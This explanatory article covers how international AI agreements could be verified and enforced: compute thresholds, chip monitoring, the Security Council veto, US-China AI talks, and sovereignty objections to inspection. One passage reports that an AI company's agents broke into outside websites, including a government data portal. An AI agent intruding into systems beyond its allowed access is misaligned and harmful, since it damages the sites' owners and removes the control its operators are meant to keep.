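# Enforcing international AI agreements: verification, sovereignty and the Security Council veto

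## What enforcing an AI agreement involves

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between states about how they and the companies on their territory will build or use AI systems. Enforcing one means getting states to keep that commitment even when they would gain by breaking it. No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, so enforcement is easiest to explain with an invented case.

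Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to cap the amount of computation used to train any new AI model. A year later, A's satellites photograph a large building in B with its own power substation and rows of cooling units. B has not reported the building under the agreement. B's government says it houses an ordinary commercial service, but A's intelligence agencies believe B is using it to train a model with far more computation than the cap allows.

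A and B first need a rule precise enough to settle what counts as a violation. For example, they must decide whether B breaks the agreement by splitting one large job into five smaller ones, each under the cap, and whether the cap covers B's armed forces. The next step is verification, which is any process by which parties to an agreement check whether the others are complying. A photograph of a roof is not enough here, because it doesn't show the calculations inside the building. A would need records, measurements or a visit, and B controls access to all of them. Even if A gets its evidence, someone must still rule on it, because B will dispute it and other governments have no reason to take A's word. A non-compliance finding is an authorised body's formal decision that a party has broken an agreement. In the strict sense, enforcement is only the final step of stopping, reversing or penalising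 a violation once someone has found it.

The tasks depend on one another, and later ones also affect earlier ones. A vague rule gives B an excuse that inspectors cannot refute. Even an excellent inspection settles nothing if A and B just contradict each other afterwards. B will also consider the likely response before deciding whether to admit inspectors. If refusing them has no consequences, while admitting them may expose a violation, B has every reason to refuse.

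### Training runs, chips and data centres

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a file containing billions of numbers. A computer combines those numbers with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output, such as an answer. To set the numbers, the developer trains the model on enormous quantities of text or other data, repeatedly measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones and adjusting the numbers slightly. The whole process is called a training run, and for a leading model it can last for months. Running the finished model, or inference, takes far less calculation per request, although the total across millions of requests is large.

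Compute means the computing hardware, or the amount of calculation, needed to train and run an AI model. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by how many FLOP it can perform per second. Almost all of this calculation happens on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the purpose. Analysts commonly compare chips with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which performs roughly 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second at the precision typical of training. They express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance.

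Suppose A and B set their cap at 10^26 FLOP, an illustrative figure, and chips in a real training run achieve about 40 percent of their peak speed. Then 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second and reach the cap in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 10,000 H100s, the same run takes about 290 days. An inspector who has counted B's chips therefore knows how soon B could break the rule, but not whether it has. The inspector must also know what the chips were doing. The same chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next, so B's innocent explanation could be true.

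Still, hardware on this scale is hard to disguise. The chips sit together in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s draw about 140 megawatts, more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. A finished model, by contrast, is a file that someone can copy. This difference is the main reason proposals for AI agreements so often begin with a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which an agreement's rules apply.

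### Consent and the Security Council

International law gives A very little power over B unless B has agreed to it in advance. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and many treaties let a member leave after giving notice. There is no world police force to enter B's building, and B has no general duty to admit foreign inspectors.

The United Nations Security Council is the main exception to the principle of consent, because its decisions can bind every UN member, including those that opposed them. It has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members (the permanent five), and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any of the permanent five can veto it by voting against it. If the Council determines, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that a threat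 to the peace exists, it can order sanctions such as trade bans and asset freezes, and authorise force.

Nuclear arms control relies on this arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, using accounting records, seals, cameras and inspections, together called safeguards. It can report a state's non-compliance to the Security Council, but has little power to punish states itself.

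Suppose A and B are the United States and China. Each can veto any Security Council sanction against itself, so the only body with authority to compel a state that has not consented cannot compel the two states that matter most. The distribution of compute shows how much they matter. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) placed about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and about 15 percent in China, as of March 2025. Those shares are rough, because the dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total, Chinese facilities are harder to trace through public records, and both countries have built a great deal since. No international body keeps a register that would give a better number. But even a large error would leave most of the world's AI compute on the territory of two veto holders.

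If the United States and China both wanted to stop a third country from building a banned AI system, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom did not object, the Security Council could order sanctions, much as it has over nuclear programmes. But the Council cannot hold the United States and China to an agreement with each other, because either could veto enforcement.

### What the United Nations has built so far

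Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that UN discussion of AI began in 2013 with a human rights expert's report on autonomous weapons and moved into arms control talks in Geneva the following year. She said the Security Council "has followed rather than led". The Council held its first formal debate on AI in July 2023.

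At the Security Council's debate of 24 September 2025, states disagreed about international control of AI, and they still do. According to Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, many speakers, including the South Korean president and the British deputy prime minister, called for formal measures to control military uses of AI. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The Council returned to the subject in an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, a meeting on 23 September, and an open debate on 24 November about resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change.

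The Security Council has produced little on AI so far. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, credits it with repeated debates and some statements but mentions no resolution on AI. The paper also finds that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks, that its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for an AI-enabled act, and that it has done little to work out when AI would amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39. Because the Council's power to order sanctions depends on a determination under that article, the last gap matters even in a case against a state without a veto. According to the paper, the permanent five lack the consensus needed to create a dedicated Council body on AI, so it recommends adapting existing tools, beginning with regular briefings.

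According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, when states repeat a phrase such as "meaningful human control" in debate after debate, they gradually help to form customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. They also make the opposite position harder to defend. This could in time help establish the rule in the case of A and B, but it would not give anyone access to the building.

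Two newer institutions operate outside the Council. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, assesses the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all UN members state their views. It opened at the General Assembly on 25 September 2025, and the Assembly agreed to further sessions in 2026 and 2027. Klare notes that the opening session did not address military questions. The panel can give governments a shared account of the evidence, which is useful to have before anyone drafts rules, but neither institution inspects facilities or rules on violations.

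On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These arrangements had yet to be created. In the same speech he again urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject on which talks had begun in Geneva some twelve years earlier.

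### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States have moved faster with each other than through the UN, though not very far. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, as a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, the two governments formalized the arrangement during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. China's list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)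 shows that the White House announced the same two items in nearly the same words, but replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also did not announce who would answer. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and "who sits at each end".

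The channel could still be useful. In 2026 the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times, observed that if agents similarly got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear means of assuring the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline would provide that means, but it would not let either government verify what the other said. If A rang B about the unexplained building, B could repeat that it houses a commercial service, and nothing in the September texts would oblige B to prove it.

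Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the public accounts of what they agreed do not quite match. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had long argued against regulating AI. It also reported that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

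Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, described a more definite agreement. In an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This is the closest the two countries have come to a rule, but no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments have yet to decide what counts as a major action or how much human involvement is enough, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither has announced a penalty for breaking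 the understanding. Monitoring this pledge would also be harder than monitoring a cap on training runs, because it concerns who makes decisions inside a military command and there is no building to photograph.

The United States and China also disagree on the proper forum. Asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China wants the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. Washington already puts pressure on China without an agreement to enforce. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and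 Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a real step towards common methods, but far short of letting a rival test one's models. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report on the preparations, gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue, again within the trade talks. No public result of that round is known. The presidents are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs and an expiring trade truce will also take up their time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in a report by the news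 agency AFP that The Straits Times carried before Shenzhen, and nothing the two governments have published since suggests otherwise.

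## Writing a rule that can be checked

A rule is easiest to check when it depends on something an outsider can measure. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. They could still argue about the size of a particular explosion, but the limit was clear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites that treaty as a precedent for putting numbers in an AI agreement. Under its draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen has no numerical limit.

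An AI agreement could limit the chips a state holds, the compute it uses for training, the capabilities of its models, the uses people make of them, or their role in weapons. These options differ in how much a state must reveal to show it is complying, and in how closely the limit matches the harm other states fear.

### What a verifier would have to observe

A limit on chips demands the least of the verifier, who must know how many chips a state has, of what type and where, and be confident that none are missing, but doesn't need to know what they compute. Scher and colleagues would require states to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An agreement could also restrict how chips are connected, because a large training run needs thousands of them exchanging data quickly. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*,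 call such measures blunt. These measures expose few secrets, but they slow down permitted work, and they can probably make a large training run slower and more expensive without preventing it.

To check a limit on training compute, the verifier must also find out what the chips did. For each large run, it needs the total number of operations and evidence that those operations produced the declared model. The developer might have to disclose its data, algorithms and settings, which are among its most valuable secrets. Checking before training requires the developer to reveal its plans early, but waiting until afterwards may mean finding a violation only once the banned model exists.

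A limit on capabilities more directly targets what governments fear, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. To check compliance, the verifier needs access to the model and reliable tests. Scher and colleagues would have preferred this kind of rule, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a state could break the rule by accident and find out only from the tests.

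Checking rules on deployment, meaning how people use a finished model, requires the verifier to examine users' requests and the model's answers, or at least a random sample of them. These contain personal data and business secrets. They may also be ambiguous, because a security tester and a criminal can ask the same question about a flaw in a program. If someone copies the model to hardware outside the agreement, the verifier can't see how it is used there.

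### Which agreements could be verified

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues published ratings for five families of AI agreement, splitting the last into data centres and weapons.

| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
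| Pool resources | Working jointly towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and stopping dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Rules on training and running models | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" arise because a state that gives away chips or knowledge must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. Pooling rates better because members can see what their joint institution does with its resources. Emergency measures face an extra difficulty because a mechanism that lets other countries shut down a dangerous AI system would also let an enemy shut down a useful one.

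The biggest change is for data centres, which go from "no" to "yes". This depends on states installing monitoring equipment and building a neutral data centre where they can run checks without seeing each other's secrets. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. These estimates are expert judgements about a system nobody has tried at scale, but they rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and heavy military use of AI.

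Rules on weapons are the hardest to check because an inspection would give away military secrets. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy devise a countermeasure, so even a state that is complying has good reason to refuse inspection. Suppose a state promises that none of its drones will fire without a human command, and a neutral inspector confirms that the AI on board cannot operate the trigger. The state could still change the software the next day, or leave the drone as it is and have a distant computer send the command in place of a person.

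To catch that, the inspector would need records of how B actually used the drone. Harack and colleagues discuss a proposal in which B would log each decision and immediately hand over a short code calculated from the log. B could reveal the log months or years later, and the inspector could use the code to check whether anyone had altered it. The technology for this exists. But human inspectors who read the log would learn about B's operations, and automating the judgement of whether an attack was lawful would be extremely difficult. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement falls into this category.

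### Where proposals set the limit

Training compute is the usual compromise. It reveals more than a count of chips, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it converts easily into hardware. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 completes about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day:

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 290 chips for the same period. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to estimate the total, from the model's design instead of the hardware. If the two results differ, the verifier has grounds to question the developer's declaration.

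*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements. Four deal mainly with verification methods and do not specify the number. The other four, all from 2025, are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table shows the results of the arithmetic above.

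| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring required above | Limits on computing speed | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 | 290,000 |
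| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 | 290,000 |

The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of 1,000, largely because the bans have different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress at the frontier. They argue that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and that guessing too high could be catastrophic, so they chose a limit slightly below the compute used for leading models in August 2025. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, making the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, sets the ban far higher but requires a licence from 10^25 FLOP. In both schemes, whoever grants the licences would exercise most of the control.

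Miotti and colleagues would also limit hardware to a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, hardware at that limit would need almost eight years to perform the amount of computation at which their training ban begins. A developer would therefore reach the speed limit long before the ban's threshold, unless it combined several installations.

A rule that limits computation must also define how to count operations. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so two states could count the same run differently. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, assuming the chips run at nearly full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, it would take 18 days.

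### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A fixed threshold weakens over time because developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose A and B ban training above 10^26 FLOP because they fear what a model trained with that much compute could do. Three years later, a developer could reach the same capability with 1/27 of the compute, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A 100-day run would need about 1,070 H100s instead of 29,000. The run would be legal, and the facility would be small enough to be hard to find if B wanted to hide it.

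The threefold rate is uncertain. It comes from a study of language models that was published before developers began releasing "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the true rate were twofold, the developer in this example would need about 3,600 chips after three years; at fivefold, it would need about 230. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

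The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which they compare with the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could have matched that model within the limit by August 2026, and the safety margin would have disappeared. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. But research leaves much less to inspect than a data centre does, so they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

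The alternative is to revise the threshold over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but Heim and Koessler point out reasons to raise it too, for instance if models above it prove harmless or if the rule begins to burden many small developers. Between rivals, every revision means renegotiating the agreement. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days, after which either the United States or China could block it.

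### Training in stages and at several sites

After the first long training run, known as pre-training, developers refine the model in further stages, together called post-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave post-training out of the compute count. It usually added about 1 percent to the compute of the main run, and 14 percent in the largest comparable case they knew of. Many companies might also modify the same model, and each would have to measure the compute again if post-training counted.

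Heim had changed his advice by 2025, when he co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues for the European Commission's research service. It found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters. That is the safer choice for a treaty, since leaving out a stage of training gives developers a reason to move work into it. Scher and colleagues would go further and ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, mainly to deal with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Many can be downloaded, so a treaty could not recall them, but it could forbid anyone to improve them substantially.

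Developers can also use more compute when a model is answering, by letting it work on a problem for longer. A training threshold doesn't count this compute. To limit it, a verifier would have to know how much compute each user consumed, which brings back the privacy problems of regulating deployment.

B might also split one large job into five smaller ones, each below the cap. Applying the cap to the total training that contributes to a model can prevent this, but then the verifier must be able to tell a new model from a half-trained one. Training a new model starts from random numbers. Harack and colleagues suggest that developers take those numbers from a source the verifier can check, so that they cannot pass off a half-trained model as a new one.

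Splitting a training run between sites is harder to deal with. If B trains one model in 29 buildings with 1,000 chips each, a cap on total FLOP still applies, but A no longer has a single huge building to notice. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, asks whether this will make compute thresholds permanently unworkable. Harack and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that such training will lose little efficiency, and conclude that verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

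Scher and colleagues try to close the gap with their definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same task over a network. A single cluster of 16 H100s, the largest they would leave unmonitored, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Eighteen such clusters working together could do it in 100 days if their slow connections didn't delay the work. The chips would cost about $9 million at 2025 prices. The definition makes that arrangement illegal, but someone would still have to discover that the 18 clusters were cooperating.

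### Whether compute is the right thing to limit

Heim and Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds soon after the United States and the European Union adopted them. A US executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to test the model and reduce the risks. Heim and Koessler argued that more compute generally brings more capability and that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can verify how much a developer used. Because compute is expensive, a threshold also spares small developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds for this last reason, as the best available way to limit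 the burden of regulation.

The usual objection is that compute is a poor proxy for danger, since a large model may be harmless and a small one designed for biological research may be dangerous. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked in 2024 whether regulators should instead evaluate a system's actual risks, regardless of its training cost. Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is crude but argue that a threshold should only be a first filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, then base the developer's obligations on what they find.

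That reply supports the lower tier in the proposals, where a run triggers monitoring or a licence requirement. It doesn't support an outright ban, which would prohibit a run based on its compute alone. The case for a ban has to rest on Scher and colleagues' argument that nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that finding out afterwards may be too late. Someone who rejects that argument has little reason to accept a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

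A trigger for scrutiny works only if someone has the right to investigate. The European Commission can demand information from a company that wants to sell in the EU. But if B reports a run above the threshold, A can examine the model only if B has already agreed to let it.

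## Getting states to accept outside monitoring

Governments tend to cite sovereignty, a state's right to run its own affairs, when they refuse outside monitoring, but their reasons differ. A state might object to the agreement's limits on AI, or to any foreign body that would administer them. It might accept the limits but fear what inspectors would learn, or what their equipment could do to its computers. It might expect the agreement to keep it permanently behind a rival, or say that its data centres belong to private companies and aren't the government's to open. Anyone designing an agreement has to work out which objection is the real one. For example, hiding trade secrets from inspectors won't win over a government that rejects the limits.

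### What governments have said

The United States has made the broadest objection. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised control of AI and said the way forward lay in "the independence and sovereignty of nations", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He also argued that heavy regulation concentrates power and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.

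In Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios defined sovereignty in more commercial terms. "Real AI sovereignty", he said in remarks quoted in Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*, means "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people, without first trying to build everything at home. A country that took this advice would probably buy from American companies, and many other governments would call that dependence a loss of sovereignty.

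Kratsios returned to the Council on 23 September 2026. He said international dialogue could not be allowed to "drift towards global governance" and that each country should regulate for its own people, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). Trump repeated his opposition to global rules at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that November, saying "we won't allow that to happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The administration leaves some room for cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that Washington was still talking to allies about coordinating responses to certain security threats.

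China's preference for the UN extends to the Security Council. Its executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Council in September 2025 that it was indispensable to AI governance, according to the UN transcript. He called for common standards based on broad consensus and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security to justify technological barriers. He did not propose inspections. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in 2023 and Ma cited, also asks states to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products.

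In 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* noted that Beijing was also adopting Chinese models in pursuit of "algorithmic sovereignty". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN, which is a much weaker position than agreeing to let foreigners into a Chinese data centre. Although China hosted the 2026 APEC summit, it got little on AI into the leaders' joint text, which only praised efforts to advance discussion, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026).

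Russia wants the UN to coordinate AI policy but objects to the Security Council doing it. Its delegate complained in 2025 that Western states were overrepresented on the Council and could impose rules that preserved their technological lead, and he asked who would decide which uses of AI were responsible. France and Britain are more willing to accept common rules. At a September 2026 meeting, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international regulatory framework, and his British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

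Countries without the most advanced AI models have a different worry about foreign control, because they already depend on foreign technology. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that Africa had 18 percent of the world's population but only 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Sierra Leone wanted a global framework to restrain the few countries and companies that dominate AI, and Panama wanted independent audits of AI systems. These governments would have little to lose from inspections because they have few large data centres, but their consent would not give inspectors access to those in the United States or China.

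### Whether the objection is to outsiders or to limits

A state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a treaty, including one that admits inspectors, which weakens the claim that no outside body may govern its technology. The United States has repeatedly made such treaties. New START, the nuclear arms treaty with Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. International inspectors also visit American chemical plants. In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, though he did not explain what it would check or who would run it.

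In 2026, Kratsios objected to "a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. An agreement with China wouldn't need one, because each country could inspect the other under a treaty that the US Senate had approved. Senate approval would also fit his demand that Americans' own representatives make the rules.

However, Kratsios also said there was no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global structures. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. A government that believes it is winning and sees little danger has no reason to accept a limit, however good or discreet the monitoring is. It would first have to change its mind about the danger or about its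 chances of staying ahead.

Monitoring may still have to come before agreement. A government that would accept a limit if its rival did the same cannot agree to one while the rival could cheat undetected. Harack and colleagues point out that states did not conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify compliance, which took decades. Developing verification methods before governments want an agreement could therefore save a great deal of time if they later want one.

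### What inspectors would learn

Suppose B accepts the limit and lets A's inspectors into the building to find out how much computation took place there. The inspectors might also see how B connects its chips, how it guards the site and which customers use it. If they examine the training code, they might learn methods that took a company years to develop. If B's armed forces rent part of the building, A would also know where to aim a cyberattack or a missile.

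This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which the access that proves a state's compliance may also expose its secrets. Its severity depends partly on how much a check reveals beyond compliance. A measurement that revealed only whether B had exceeded the cap would do B very little harm, while a tour of the building with an expert from A could do a lot. The severity also depends on what A already knows. Harack and colleagues observe that if A's spies have already discovered everything an inspector might see by accident, the inspection gives nothing more away.

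The trade-off makes a refusal hard to interpret. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack his regime. Outsiders could easily take this obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. If B turns inspectors away from a military data centre, A will not know whether B is protecting military secrets or hiding a violation.

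Inspectors are likely to ask for more access over time. A state can show that a declared data hall is being used as it claims, but it is much harder to show that no undeclared hall exists. The more places inspectors ask to see to rule one out, the more unrelated secrets the state must risk exposing.

Inspectors would want to check that every chip is at its declared location, but an army that relies on those chips won't want to disclose where an enemy could target them. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built inside shipping containers, which a state could move to undisclosed places while sealed equipment continued to monitor the chips. Inspectors would then know what the chips were doing without knowing where they were, but they couldn't check the state's declaration against satellite photographs. A cheaper precaution is to build AI data centres away from sensitive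 military sites, so that inspectors don't have to enter those sites.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

States also fear monitoring equipment because a device that can report on a computer might be able to spy on it or switch it off. In the summer of 2025, China accused Nvidia of building such capabilities into the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The US government had blocked sales of the chip in April and said in mid-July that it would allow them again.

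Members of the US Congress had introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, aiming to catch smugglers who were diverting them to China. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of a "backdoor", a hidden way into a system, in its H20 chip. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told Nvidia to provide supporting documents but published no evidence of a backdoor.

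Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against ever building in a backdoor or a "kill switch". He wrote that hackers and hostile governments would look for such a feature, and that a flaw in it would put every customer at risk. He distinguished these features from optional software that a device's owner controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

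Nvidia and Beijing both had other motives. Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China without new conditions from Washington, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. The summons is therefore weak evidence about the H20, but better evidence of how a monitored state will react. American politicians had only proposed a law to find smuggled chips when a Chinese regulator treated it as a way for a rival to control Chinese computers.

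Nvidia's denial was also almost impossible to check. An AI chip contains billions of components, and its maker keeps the design and production process secret. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can feasibly verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and the techniques that might come closest would destroy it. Even an honest manufacturer could not prove that a new monitoring feature had no second purpose. An agreement that relied on A's companies adding such a feature to B's chips would immediately face this problem.

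### Who falls behind and who owns the machines

Some governments suspect that rules would lock in the lead of the countries already ahead. At the Security Council in 2025, Pakistan's defence minister said that AI must not become a "technological monopoly" and that attempts to monopolise a strategic advantage would fail, according to the United Nations transcript. This objection can be correct even when a rule applies equally to every state. If state A has already trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP when it and state B agree to cap training at 10^26 FLOP, A keeps its model and B is not allowed to train an equal one.

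To change that, A would have to give something up, for example by sharing access to its model, accepting limits on improving it, or letting B catch up before the cap takes effect. The United States has the opposite concern, that it would lose its lead under an agreement. Monitoring makes the bargaining harder because the leader has more valuable methods to protect. If inspectors from B learn how A trains its models, B could close part of the gap.

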